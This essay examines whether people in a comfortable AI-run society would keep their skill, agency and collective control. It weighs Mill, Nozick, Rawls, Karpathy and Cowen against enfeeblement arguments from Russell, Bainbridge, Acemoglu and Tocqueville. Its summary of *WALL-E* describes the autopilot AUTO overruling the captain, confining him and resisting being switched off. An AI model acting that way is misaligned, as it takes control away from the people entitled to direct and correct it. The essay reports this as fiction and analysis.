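# Human agency in a society run by AI: the WALL-E scenario and the argument from diverse interests

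## What the WALL-E scenario is, and what agency means in it

The WALL-E scenario is a possible future in which machines look after people so well that people lose the skill, the habit and finally the wish to act for themselves. The name comes from Pixar's 2008 animated film *WALL-E*, in which the last humans live as passengers on a starship that robots run. Most warnings about advanced artificial intelligence concern systems that harm people or seize power from them, but in this scenario the systems work, and the worry is about people who no longer need to do anything.

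In an AI-run society, AI systems do most economic work and make or prepare most public decisions, while people live in material comfort. Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether people there would still build skills, pursue their own projects and steer their society. Optimists point to how much people differ in what they enjoy, while pessimists point to how readily people stop doing what a machine will do for them. They disagree partly because "agency" covers several abilities, and a person can have some without the others.

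### The film

Andrew Stanton's film *WALL-E* is set in 2805. Seven hundred years earlier, a megacorporation called Buy n Large evacuated humanity from a ruined Earth and left robots behind to clear the rubbish, but the clean-up failed. On the starship Axiom, the evacuees' descendants have grown helplessly obese and move about in hoverchairs while robots cater to their every whim. Two passengers, John and Mary, hardly notice their surroundings until they each meet WALL-E, a stray robot, by chance.

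The ship's captain, B. McCrea, is not much better off, because an autopilot called AUTO flies the ship. When a probe brings a living plant back from Earth, McCrea learns that he can send the ship home by placing the plant in a detector on board. AUTO stops him because it is still following a secret order from 2110, when the head of Buy n Large told the autopilots never to let anyone return because Earth had become too toxic. It is now 695 years later, and the planet has begun to recover. McCrea tries to overrule AUTO, which confines him to his quarters. He escapes, tricks the autopilot with an image of the plant, stands up from his chair and switches AUTO off by hand.

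People who use the film as a warning often leave out the ending. The ship returns to Earth, the passengers take their first steps on the ground, and humans and robots start restoring the planet together. Stanton felt that half the audience at one screening expected the humans to die out soon afterwards because they couldn't cope, and the director Jim Capobianco made an end-credits sequence to show that they managed.

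Neither the hoverchairs nor the happy ending in a cartoon is evidence of how real people would behave. The passengers' physical decline also has a mixed origin. An early version of it grew out of a physiologist's remarks to Stanton about atrophy during long weightlessness, which is a different cause from having robot servants. Stanton also wanted the captain, McCrea, to seem unchallenged rather than stupid. McCrea can still act and lacks only an occasion to do so. Anyone who uses the Axiom as a warning therefore still has to argue that the passengers would stay in their chairs when an occasion came.

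### Forster's Machine and Russell's cruise ship

The idea is almost a century older than the film. In *The Machine Stops*, the English novelist E. M. Forster (1909) imagined people who live underground, each alone in a small room with buttons that summon food, clothing, music and hot baths. His main character, Vashti, is busy. She lectures on the history of music, listens to other people's lectures, exchanges ideas with a huge circle of friends and complains that she has no time. But she has no say over the conditions of her life. She cannot even change the size of her bed, which she dislikes, because beds are the same size all over the world. Her contemporaries have also lost simple physical skills. When a traveller drops a book, he feels his arm to find out how the muscles failed him instead of picking the book up.

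Each person who tends the Machine knows their own part of it, and in the end "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole". Faults appear, first in the music and later in the artificial fruit and the bath water. People complain, then get used to them. Eventually the apparatus that repairs everything else needs repair too. The air and light begin to fail, and when the Machine stops, the inhabitants die. Forster leaves some survivors, outcasts on the surface whom the Machine's people had thought dead.

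Forster's catastrophe depends on a breakdown, so his story is a poor guide to a society whose machines keep working. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, summarises the story in *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) and then removes the breakdown. By his count, more than a hundred billion people have lived, and they have spent something like a trillion person-years on learning and teaching. This was necessary because knowledge could survive only if each generation learned it. Machines that can both store knowledge and act on it remove the practical reason to keep learning and teaching. Russell thinks that once that reason had gone, the change would be very hard to reverse, and people would become "passengers in a cruise ship run by machines", on a cruise that never ends.

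He adds that this is exactly what *WALL-E* envisaged, though in the film the Axiom's cruise does end, because one passenger stands up. The film doesn't share Russell's claim about reversal, and most of his argument depends on it, because a loss of skill that people can recover from in a generation matters much less than one they cannot.

Russell calls the loss enfeeblement, the gradual decline of human skill and initiative through reliance on machines. At a meeting in Dubai, reported by the business news site Zawya, he asked whether AI would still "enfeeble our civilisation" and produce a "Wall E world" in which "everyone is incapable of everything", even if all the safety problems had solutions and AI was beneficial. He does not treat this as certain. In an interview with Maciej Chojnowski, he said people might develop a culture of learning for its own sake, for the richer inner life it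 brings, though he did not think this was necessarily the most likely result of current trends.

Russell has since put the point more sharply. *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* (Katie Forster, AFP, 2026) reports his view that a system which takes over all cognitive functions, including deciding and planning, turns a person into "less than a human being". In the same interview, he said that younger people in particular were pushing back against this. That slightly supports the optimists, since people who resent the hoverchair are not yet like the film's passengers. It is weak evidence about later generations, though, who may grow up with such systems and not notice them, just as Vashti in E. M. Forster's story does not notice the hum of the Machine because she has heard it since birth.

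### What the question takes for granted

Asking about agency in an AI-run society means assuming that AI systems do what people ask of them, that everyone's material needs are met, and that no AI system takes over. These assumptions are not forecasts, and Russell himself doubts that the last one will hold. Nathan Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* (2026), quotes him as saying that people might coexist with AI systems indefinitely "and even flourish" if designers build in safety from the beginning. But Russell added that most of the people he talks to believe it is already too late, because people will lose control of AI before anyone solves the control problem. Assuming that people keep control is a way to isolate a difficulty that would remain even if work on AI safety succeeded completely.

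Material comfort is a large assumption too. In an interview with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt (2026), Russell said that companies could technically run without human leadership, perhaps with only the shareholders left. The decisive question would then be who owns an industry in which AI creates most of the value. The WALL-E scenario assumes that societies have answered this question in a way that leaves everybody well provided for.

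Even if AI always does what people ask, that leaves open whose requests count, who can withdraw them, and whether anybody is paying enough attention to notice when they should. AUTO was following an order, but the man who gave it had been dead for centuries, McCrea had never heard of it, and the conditions it was based on had changed. AUTO's mutiny does break the no-takeover assumption. But McCrea's command was a formality well before the mutiny, when he and the autopilot had no conflict.

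### Skill, personal agency and collective control

A person in such a society might keep or lose any of the following.

- **Skill** is what a person can do unaided.
- **Personal agency** is a person's ability to choose projects and carry them out by their own effort and skill.
- **Collective control** is people's ability, together, to set the direction of their society and to overrule the systems that run it.

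Marta, an invented example, is an amateur cellist in a city that AI systems run well. She has practised for two hours every morning for twenty years, and most professionals would respect her playing. Nobody pays her or needs her to play, and any machine in the building could produce a better recording in seconds. She also has a great deal of personal agency. She chose the instrument, she chooses the music, and last year she talked three neighbours into forming a quartet.

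Then the planning system closes the hall where the quartet rehearses, because the space will serve more residents as a clinic. The decision may well be right, but neither Marta nor anyone else in the city has a vote on it, an official to persuade or a way to find out what would have changed the result. Her cello playing gives her no collective control. Ten thousand more cellists would not change that unless practising somehow led them to demand a say and gave them the means to get one. Some people think it would, but that is a causal claim that needs its own evidence.

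These abilities can also change independently in other ways. Suppose Marta lets a coaching program decide her pieces, practice schedule and interpretation, and follows its decisions. Her skill may grow, but her personal agency shrinks. Or suppose arthritis ends her playing, and she learns to run a concert series for beginners that she started herself. She keeps her agency even though she has lost a skill. Now suppose the city restores elections and gives the council real power to overrule the planning system. Marta gains a share in collective control, which she would have even if she had never learned to play.

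Evidence about one of these abilities can therefore mislead us about another. Full music schools and crowded climbing walls would be strong evidence against a loss of personal agency, but little evidence about who decides what the city does. A well-attended election would be some evidence of collective control, if voters understood enough to use it, but no evidence about whether they could cook a meal. Neither Russell's cruise ship nor the film separates these losses. In the film, the captain gets back on his feet and retakes control of the ship in the same scene.

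### Delegation in 2026, and four views of where it leads

People have already delegated much of their work to AI, most visibly in AI development. By June 2026, the AI model Claude was writing 80% of the code at Anthropic, the company that makes it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026).

People can hand over the writing of code and still make the decisions. Another of Anthropic's results bears more directly on agency. According to The Next Web, the company took difficult junctures from real research sessions and tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than the human researcher had. Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Directing research is largely a matter of choosing what to try next, so a researcher who defers to the model at these points gives up some control over the research as well as the labour.

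People can also hand over longer tasks than before. In March 2024 Anthropic's best model could manage tasks that take a person about four minutes. METR, a non-profit, measures how long a task AI systems can complete. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a later METR result of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. People outside AI companies delegate work in this way too. In a study of its programming tool Claude Code, Anthropic put average use in 2026 at 20 hours a week, half of an ordinary working week.

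Those users are hard to fit into the definition of personal agency, because they choose the project but the machine carries out much of it. If directing a machine well takes effort and judgement of its own, a programmer who does so has exchanged one skill for another. If directing it mostly means approving what it proposes, the programmer is closer to McCrea, who also gave his approval.

These figures all concern software and research, not government. Russell suggested to Handelsblatt, half in jest, that if societies ever reserved certain professions for humans, politicians would protect their own first. That would keep people in office, but McCrea also held office, and it had no effect on the ship's course until he stood up.

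There are four main positions on where further delegation would lead. According to the argument from diverse interests, people want such different things that many will keep pursuing skill and control even when nobody has to. Those who fear enfeeblement, including Russell, expect comfort and automation to erode skill and initiative until few people can act for themselves or care to. Those who warn of gradual disempowerment think people will lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if they remain active, because these will no longer depend on human participation. A fourth group holds that the challenges people set themselves, in games, crafts, sport or study, provide enough agency for a good life, even if machines do all the necessary work.

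## The case that people's different interests will keep many of them striving

Some people would take the hoverchair. Others would want to get out of it by lunchtime, and a few would take it apart to see how it worked. The main argument against the WALL-E scenario starts from differences like these:

1. People differ widely in what they enjoy, admire and find worth doing.
2. Many people like using a skill, running a project of their own or having a say in public affairs, either for its own sake or because it sets them apart from other people.
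3. An AI-run society removes the need for effort but leaves these motives in place, and it gives people more time to act on them.
4. People who have a motive, and the time and freedom to act on it, generally do act on it.

Therefore, in an AI-run society, many people will go on building skills, pursuing their own projects and seeking a share in collective control.

The conclusion is vague about how many people will keep striving. "Many" could mean a few per cent, most people, or however many it takes to keep a society under human control. Some writers who support the argument have only one of these in mind, and evidence for one can be useless for another.

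### Why one kind of life won't suit everyone

In the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that a man can't get a coat or a pair of boots to fit him unless they are made to measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and asked whether it is any easier to fit him with a life. Mill argued that the same way of living keeps one person's faculties in good order and crushes another person's inner life. He listed harmless tastes, including rowing, music, chess, cards and study, and observed that many people like each of them and many don't.

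Mill also imagined something close to an AI-run society, in which machines in human form could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try legal cases and say prayers. He thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the imperfect people of his own day for these automatons. But this is a judgement about what is valuable, and it gives no reason to expect that people would keep developing themselves once the automatons were at work.

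The rest of the chapter contains several reasons to doubt it. Mill thought that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use, and that people use them only when they make choices. Someone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs no faculty except imitation. Mill also described the average person as "moderate in inclinations", with no taste strong enough to lead to anything unusual. He thought business was almost the only outlet for energy left in England, and that whatever energy remained went into a hobby, usually a small one. An AI-run society would remove business as an outlet. If Mill was right about his contemporaries, the energy might then go into something grander, or just into more small hobbies.

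Following the Prussian scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt, Mill thought human variety depended on freedom and a variety of situations. He saw the second shrinking as people came to read the same things, visit the same places and hope for the same things. An AI-run society could increase or reduce human variety. People without jobs could live in more places and in more unusual ways, but if a handful of AI systems advise everybody, people may grow more alike for the reasons Mill gave. He also warned that people who have not seen diversity for some time soon become unable to imagine it. If he was right, the optimists' argument depends on people's differences lasting through the first few generations of comfort.

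The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued from the same differences, in the third part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), that a utopia would have to be a framework in which people could found, join and leave communities of very different kinds. He listed dozens of people, among them Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Picasso and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and found it incredible that one kind of life could be best for them all.

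Nozick supported this with a thought experiment, which Bader reconstructs in *The framework for utopia*. In it, anyone can create a world by imagining it, and anyone in that world can imagine another one and leave. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another stable world they would rather live in. The stable worlds are the utopias, and there are many of them because people judge worlds by their own standards. In real life, communities take the place of worlds. An AI-run society on this plan might have a town of musicians, a valley where people farm without machines and a resort where machines do everything. The passengers of the Axiom would be one community among thousands, and nobody would have to join them.

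But Bader points out that Nozick's test measures only whether institutions suit the preferences people already have, and that a single uniform community would pass if everyone wanted the same thing. Nozick had to rule out imagining inhabitants designed to want, above all, to live in the world they are in, because otherwise any world could count as a utopia. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use his framework against the WALL-E scenario. If centuries of comfort have shaped the passengers' wishes to fit the ship, they will choose to stay, and the Axiom will look like a utopia.

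Bader adds that people staying is not evidence that they are content if leaving is too hard. Losing skills can make it too hard. A passenger who would love to farm, but whose family forgot how to grow food three generations ago, may stay on board because they have no practical way to leave.

The framework also needs somebody to settle disputes between communities, such as the musicians and the farmers, and to make sure people can leave the community they are in. If AI systems do this, people may have a wide choice of communities but no say over the rules that govern them all.

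### Why people take on difficult things

Variety alone doesn't produce effort, since people could differ only in what they like to watch on television. Optimists also need a reason to think that many of people's interests involve using their abilities. Rawls (1999) offers one in *A Theory of Justice*, which he calls the Aristotelian Principle. Other things equal, people enjoy using the abilities they have developed, and they enjoy it more as they develop an ability further or use it in more complex ways. Someone who can play both chess and checkers will generally prefer chess, and someone who can do both algebra and arithmetic would rather study algebra.

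John Rawls, an American political philosopher, imagined activities arranged in chains, where each activity uses all the skills of the one below it and more. People tend to climb whatever chain they are on, but there are countless chains, many with nothing in common, and this tendency doesn't determine which ones a person will choose. This fits with Mill's point about variety, because the wish to get better at something is widespread but people differ in what they want to get better at.

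People stop moving up one chain of activities when going further would take time and energy they need for another they like more. That is why, in Rawls's example, nobody makes an elaborate ritual of lacing their shoes, though a prisoner with time to fill might invent one. An AI-run society would give everyone as much free time as the prisoner without confining them. Rawls also thought that people act on the desire to do things for their own sake at least when their urgent needs are met, and an AI-run society meets those needs by definition.

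Against this, learning is hard work. Rawls describes a race between the growing satisfaction of being good at something and the growing strain of getting better. A person stops where the gain from a little more skill only just makes up for the burden of acquiring it. He set aside pay and other outside rewards when he explained why people put up with practice, but here they matter a great deal, because automation removes many of them. Let *b* be the enjoyment that the next level of skill adds, *w* the outside reward and *c* the strain. A learner carries on as long as

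*b* + *w* ≥ *c*.

Suppose that each new level of Korean adds 6 units of enjoyment and 4 units of career benefit, and that moving up to level *n* takes *n* units of strain. The learner stops at level 10. If machine translation removes the career benefit, the learner stops at level 6. If an excellent tutor then halves the strain, the learner reaches level 12, two levels higher than before translation was automated. More absorbing entertainment would work against the tutor, because an hour of study would then mean giving up more fun. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement fairly well. Optimists expect the strain to fall by more than the outside reward does, and the Aristotelian Principle doesn't settle whether they are right.

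Rawls's evidence for the principle is also thin. He appeals to everyday life, the play of children and animals, and a plausible evolutionary story. He believes the tendency it describes is strong, but accepts that other inclinations and fears can override it and that some people lack it. One of his examples is a clever man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. Rawls accepts that counting grass is this man's good, because his theory doesn't need the principle to hold for everyone. In an AI-run society, nobody would need to pay the man for mathematics, so he would give it up and count grass all day. The argument from diverse interests works only if there are not too many people like him, who use their skills only because somebody pays them.

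Some people's main chance to do complex things comes from their job. Taylor (2004) uses the Aristotelian Principle to defend one of Rawls's rules about equal opportunity, appealing to people's interest in realising themselves through work. If most people depend on work in this way, automation takes away the activity they have become most skilled at. But Rawls applied the principle beyond work, observing that people elaborate religious devotions, games and pastimes almost without end.

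He also has a good answer to the worry that nobody will bother with a skill once a machine is better at it. In his account, people need two things for self-respect: a plan of life that draws on their abilities, and associates who appreciate what they do. Their absolute level of achievement doesn't matter. The members of a mediocre choir can take each other seriously even though most of them know there are far better singers.

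### Karpathy's gym

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early days, makes a modern version of the argument in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Karpathy was building an education company at the time, partly because he feared a future like *WALL-E* in which technology advances quickly and humanity is sidelined.

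He expects that once AI has automated everything and there are no jobs to study for, people will study the way they now go to the gym. Machines lift the heavy objects, so hardly anyone needs the muscles, but people still train because it is fun and healthy and makes them attractive. He thinks most people give up on learning because the material is too hard or too easy for them. When he was learning Korean, a private tutor worked out what he knew from a very short conversation, and then always gave him something just within his reach. In 2025 he thought that no language model came close to this, but he expected that one eventually would, and that people would then learn several languages and a whole undergraduate curriculum for pleasure. In terms of the inequality above, he expects *c* to fall a great deal.

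It is a reasonable bet that people's different interests will keep many of them striving, but the gym analogy supports this less well than it seems to. People admire a muscular body partly because it is hard to get. If a perfect tutor makes it trivial to learn five languages, speaking them will impress nobody, and people who want to impress others will have to find something harder. Plenty of people with a gym nearby also never use it, so figures on exercise in rich countries are a better guide to how many people would strive than the fact that gyms exist.

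Karpathy briefly cites aristocrats and ancient Greece as small pockets of society that had, in a sense, already got past the need to work, and says that people there spent much of their time flourishing, physically or mentally. But these people had servants or slaves, and we mostly know about the ones who did something memorable. Many of them also held power, and learning to speak well or command troops helped them keep it. Passengers on the self-flying ship in WALL-E have no such power to keep, so they lack that reason to learn rhetoric.

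Karpathy sounds unsure in his interview with Patel. He says he is betting on a "timelessness of human nature", and that if he is wrong and the world ends up like *WALL-E*, the outcome would be terrible whatever else AI managed to build.

### Cowen's surplus of meaning

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks people will have too much to do. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) predicted "a surfeit of meaning for quite a long time" and made fun of the idea that people will spend their time playing the flute or petting sheep. He thinks they will have to rebuild every human institution, from think tanks and film studios to churches and governments, which he considers the most ambitious task humanity has ever taken on. He expects this to be slow because people are involved. Americans took forty years to distribute electricity well, and he expects AI to take less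 time than that, but more than a year or two.

Some of this is quite persuasive, but it is about the transition to an AI-run society rather than the society itself. Cowen rejects the forecast of mass unemployment and expects a great many people to work at gathering data, taking part in experiments and helping other countries adopt AI. He allows that the flute and the sheep may come in some very distant future, and an AI-run society is much closer to that future than to the busy decades he describes.

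Cowen's explanation of why people are busy also differs from the argument from diverse interests. He says he works much harder because AI has increased the rewards for extra work, and that if he were eighteen he would feel he had to work hard to avoid falling behind. These reasons concern pay and career, the *w* in the inequality, and they disappear when nobody needs a career. He expects "AI maniacs" to do best, such as a fifteen-year-old on Long Island who is building a company with AI agents and has hardly thought about college. Their drive might well outlast the rewards. That is harder to say of the rule-following London professionals he contrasts with them, and he poses a hypothetical in which two-thirds of those professionals lose their place over 20 to 25 years.

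Two of Cowen's other predictions depend less on economic pressure. He thinks people will want some things because a human made them, so that a song by Taylor Swift or a book by Hegel has a meaning no AI can copy. He also expects people to spend much of their political lives debating where legitimate authority lies, when governments and powerful AI systems compete and depend on each other. He expects AI to be better than people at this debate, but doesn't think people will let it take over the debate: "We're going to do it ourselves." None of these writers comes closer to saying that people will insist on collective control. But people can debate for years who ought to decide while an AI system goes on deciding, and Cowen expects the result to be "not narrowly democratic in the traditional sense".

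There are small signs that some people already turn convenience down. An opinion piece on GeekWire, which also draws on *WALL-E*, welcomes a trend called "friction-maxxing", whose followers reject convenience as an end in itself. The trend shows that some people feel this way, but it is little evidence that many do.

### Status that abundance cannot supply

People also strive to do better than others, and no amount of wealth can put everybody above average. The economist Fred Hirsch built his book *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) around this fact. In the chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, he argued that growth can never satisfy desires for social distinction, exclusive access and positions of leadership, and that these desires become more important as people get richer.

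Goods of this kind are called positional goods. Donald Hirsch, in *Some reflections on the positional economy 25 years on*, quotes the book's definition, which covers goods, services, jobs and social relationships that are scarce, in some absolute or socially imposed sense, or that become crowded as more people use them. An encyclopedia entry on the *positional economy* gives two examples: not everyone can be president of a company, however productive it becomes, and not everyone can have a ticket to the Super Bowl.

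AI could make food, housing and medicine abundant without ending people's striving. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, an article about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, suggests that even if AIs surpass humans in art, intellect, music and sport, humans will probably still value surpassing one another. It notes that interest in chess has grown since a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

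Status may be the strongest part of the optimists' case because it gives people a motive that doesn't depend on a love of learning. But much status-seeking involves no skill. The Economist's own example of surpassing other people is having tickets to the hottest events, which a person can get by being rich, lucky or well connected. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, complains that Hirsch's definition is far too broad. The breadth matters here because only contests that reward ability will preserve ability. Lee discusses one of Hirsch's key examples, the spread of college education, in which jobs that used to require only a high-school diploma came to require a degree. That competition made a lot of people study. If AI takes the jobs, people will lose that reason to study, and much of the studying could stop.

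Contests also produce losers, who may stop trying. Variety helps most with this problem, because it spreads people across more contests. If a million people compete in one ranking, only ten can be in the top ten, but if they divide into 10,000 clubs of a hundred members, each with its own ranking, 100,000 can be. Rawls thought it normally enough for each person to belong to some association that values what they do. A society with many different interests has room for many such associations, and even a local beekeeping prize can matter a good deal to the people who want it.

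Hirsch included leadership positions among the things people will always want, so an AI-run society will probably have candidates for mayor. People can want such a position even if it involves very little work, as Captain McCrea's did for most of his time on the Axiom.

### Some people, most people, or enough people

It is easy to show that *some* people will strive. Cowen guessed in his talk that about 2% of people might write their own sacred books with AI's help. His figure was offhand and about religion, but the same point applies to any unusual, demanding pursuit. Two per cent of eight billion is 160 million people, more than the population of Russia. Even if that many people were enthusiastic scholars, climbers and cellists, the other 7.84 billion could still spend their lives in hoverchairs, like the passengers in WALL-E.

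The claim that *most* people will strive is much stronger, and variety alone doesn't support it. Suppose that people's inclination to make an unnecessary effort follows a bell curve, and that anyone above a certain threshold will strive without being paid or pushed. If the average person is at the threshold, half of humanity strives. If the average is one standard deviation below it, the share is about 16%, and at two standard deviations it is about 2.3%. At three it is 0.13%, which is still more than ten million people. People differ from each other by the same amount in all these cases, and only the average changes. To put the average above the threshold, optimists need something like the Aristotelian Principle to hold for ordinary people as well as for keen ones. Rawls thought it did. Mill's remark about moderate inclinations suggests he would have put the average well below the threshold.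 If comfort also lowers the average over time, as those who fear enfeeblement believe, far fewer people could end up striving even if they remained as different from each other as ever.

Whether *enough* people will strive to keep collective control is a different question, because it depends on what they strive for and what powers they have. If 2% of a town of 5,000 people strive, that is a hundred people. If they pursue a hundred different interests, perhaps only one of them cares how the town's planning system reaches its decisions. Variety makes it likely that somebody will be interested in almost anything, but it weakens the optimists' case here because overruling a powerful system usually requires many people to care about the same thing at the same time.

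However, people with different interests keep an eye on different things, so musicians may notice when a rehearsal hall closes and anglers when a river changes colour. *On Liberty* makes a similar point, that under liberty there are as many possible independent centres of improvement as there are individuals. This helps only if people who notice a problem can get it fixed, which Marta, the cellist who lost her rehearsal hall, could not do. Whether a capable minority could keep control on behalf of everyone else depends far more on having that power than on the size of the minority.

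Karpathy, who is otherwise hopeful, concedes most of this point. Patel asked him whether education was meant to entertain people or to keep humanity in control of AI. Karpathy replied that eventually "it's a bit of a losing game", although he thought this was further off than most people in his industry do, and that people could get much further than they have. Patel then suggested that people in such a world might still influence decisions when an AI asked for their approval, but no longer by inventing or designing things themselves. Karpathy expected a transitional period in which people who understood a lot could still contribute to progress. In the long term, he said, "that probably goes away", and knowing things might become a sport, like powerlifting.

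So the man who expects many people to be eager students doesn't expect their learning to give them much influence over where the world is going. He concedes only that people will have little influence through their own thinking. Voters and officials could still approve or refuse what AI systems propose, though how much their approval matters will depend on whether they still understand the proposals.

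## The case that comfort and automation wear agency away

People who fear enfeeblement don't expect anyone to seize decisions from voters and officials. They expect people to go on approving what AI systems propose, to understand less of it each decade, and eventually to stop minding. No disaster has to happen along the way, and nobody has to behave foolishly. The argument is a chain:

1. A machine comes to do some task better than people do.
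2. Doing the task oneself becomes a cost without a return.
3. People practise it less.
4. Their skill decays.
5. They can no longer judge whether the machine is doing the task well.
6. Fewer people remain who can teach it.
7. The next generation never learns the skill, and so never learns what it has lost.

Suppose a town's engineers decide how much water to release from a reservoir, until an AI system takes over and makes these decisions with fewer floods and less waste. One engineer still works out the releases by hand, but she stops because it takes her a day to reach a worse answer. Ten years later she is slow and unsure of herself, and when the system proposes emptying half the reservoir in a dry spring, she can't tell whether that is a good idea or a mistake. She retires without training a successor because no student wants a job approving the system's decisions. Her grandchildren don't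 know that people once ran the reservoir.

Grey and Segerie (2025) give a short version of this reasoning in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, and compare the result to *WALL-E*. They argue that each decision to delegate to AI looks rational on its own but makes independent action a little harder. Past some threshold, society has dismantled so much of what it would need to manage without AI that going back becomes practically impossible. They assert that this threshold exists but don't test the claim. The individual steps in the argument have better support than the argument as a whole.

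### People who only supervise

The classic account of how automation erodes skill is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses industrial plants and aircraft where a computer ran the process and a human operator stood by to take over. Skilled operators change a setting with a few small actions, while novices overshoot and correct. But physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a novice again. The operator will also have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job requires more skill than usual.

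Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge thought operators could develop a working knowledge of a plant only by using what they knew and seeing the results, and would understand and remember little of what they learned in a classroom unless they also practiced it. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

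Checking the machine's decisions is harder still, and Bainbridge called it "an impossible task". Managers install the computer because it decides better than the operator, then ask the operator to confirm that it is deciding well. If the computer weighs more factors than he can, and faster, he can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies her argument to AI agents and warns that people who use agents from the start may never build the skills they would need to step in. There is already some experimental evidence of decay. The randomised trials in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that AI assistance made people less persistent and worse at working on their own.

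### How readily people stop learning

The earlier steps depend on how much less people practise once a machine helps them. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this mathematically in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, a good decision takes general knowledge, such as how reservoirs behave, and specific knowledge, such as the state of this reservoir this spring. Someone who studies her own case gains specific knowledge and, as a by-product, adds a little to the general knowledge everybody shares. An AI system that supplies the specific knowledge gives her less reason to study. General knowledge goes out of date unless people renew it, so it shrinks when they study less. Specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge, so as general knowledge shrinks, studying becomes even less rewarding.

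Whether the stock shrinks a little or disappears depends on how sharply people cut their effort when it pays less. The model sets the cost of effort *e* at *e*^α/α, which makes the elasticity of effort

*ε* = 1/(α − 1).

The elasticity of effort, *ε*, is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for a little more of it falls by 1%. If *ε* is below 4, better AI lowers the stock of general knowledge, but the stock settles above zero. If *ε* is above 4, a society whose stock starts below a tipping point loses all of it. Once the AI's advice is accurate enough, a society with *ε* above 4 loses all its general knowledge, however much it starts with.

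An elasticity of 4 is high. It means that when the reward falls by 10%, people cut their effort by about a third. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that the result depends on this number, which no one has measured. They add that curiosity, professional norms and institutional duties can all keep people working when the private reward has gone. They do cite one sign of withdrawal. In the six months after ChatGPT came out, questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help each other, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms. But the programmers may have moved the same reasoning into private chats.

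In the basic model, AI adds nothing to general knowledge, so its advice becomes worthless as people stop learning. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a version in which AI produces knowledge itself, and there the stock of general knowledge never falls to zero. An AI-run society would be closer to this second version. Services such as the water supply would keep working, so people would not learn from breakdowns how little they still understood.

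### Which losses people can undo

People can reverse the early losses fairly easily. They can make effort worthwhile again by paying for it, admiring it or requiring it. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of medicine, where compulsory years of training guarantee some learning regardless of private incentives. Practice improves skills that have decayed. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them a simulator if managers dismissed that idea. She noted that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on human training, because their operators get the least practice.

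The machine's superiority is much harder to undo. The MIT Stone Center's summary of the collapse model describes a policy that would do so, with a temporary moratorium on agentic AI while public knowledge recovers, then a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. Under that cap, the town would have to accept worse flooding so that its engineers stayed competent. Residents might vote for that once, but probably not again after a flood.

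Practice also can't restore people's ability to judge a machine whose methods no trained person can follow. Designers can keep a system checkable by making it decide at a speed people can follow and by methods they understand, but Bainbridge accepted that this might be less efficient. A society that wants to keep this option has to accept the possible loss of efficiency before its experts disappear.

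People have regained skills after losing the last person who could teach them. By the early nineteenth century the Inughuit of north-west Greenland no longer had kayaks, bows and arrows or fishing spears. In the 1860s about sixteen migrants arrived from Baffin Island and taught them to make and use all three. *Introducing the North Water* quotes one of the migrants, who remembered that the country had a great many salmon but the people there did not know the implement for spearing them.

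*Life around the North Water ecosystem* connects the Inughuit's loss to isolation, a shrinking population and technologies that needed wood. No machine had taken over their hunting, but the recovery still shows what relearning required. People from Baffin Island had kept the skill, and the Inughuit had an obvious use for it. In an AI-run society that covered the whole planet, there would be no outside group to relearn such skills from, and people who already had plenty of food would have no obvious use for them.

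So the last step in the chain is the hardest to reverse, even though nothing physically prevents it, because people who neither have a skill nor miss it have no reason to start learning it. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) thinks that this loss of caring is the real danger, and that Russell's account of enfeeblement puts too much weight on lost knowledge. Rousse sees caring as a set of skills: being open to what strikes us as important, putting it into words, committing ourselves without guarantees, and coordinating with others by making requests and promises. A system that always picks the best option and drafts every message removes the occasions for practising them.

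If an assistant had found the players for Marta's quartet, written to them and settled the dates, she would have had the quartet without talking anyone into it. Rousse's point casts doubt on the optimists' assumption that automation leaves people's motives in place. But his argument is philosophical, and he doesn't show that people who use such systems care less about anything. A football fan who has never kicked a ball can care a great deal about the game, but isn't exercising much agency. So even if people keep caring, that may do little to support the optimists' case.

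### Tocqueville's guardians

The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville made a political version of this argument in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840). He thought democratic peoples had less to fear from tyrants than from guardians. He imagined a crowd of similar people, each absorbed in private pleasures, and above them "an immense and tutelary power". It keeps them safe, supplies their needs and manages their main concerns, until all that remains is to "spare them all the care of thinking and all the trouble of living". He compared this power to a parent who tries to keep their children from growing up.

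Tocqueville believed that people lose their freedom mainly in small matters. Someone who must obey on a few great occasions can still make his own choices the rest of the time, but someone who defers every day over minor things gradually stops using his will. Elections don't repair this, because people leave their dependence just long enough to choose a master and then return to it. He doubted that people who had lost the habit of governing themselves could choose their governors well. The closure of Marta's rehearsal hall is the kind of small matter he had in mind.

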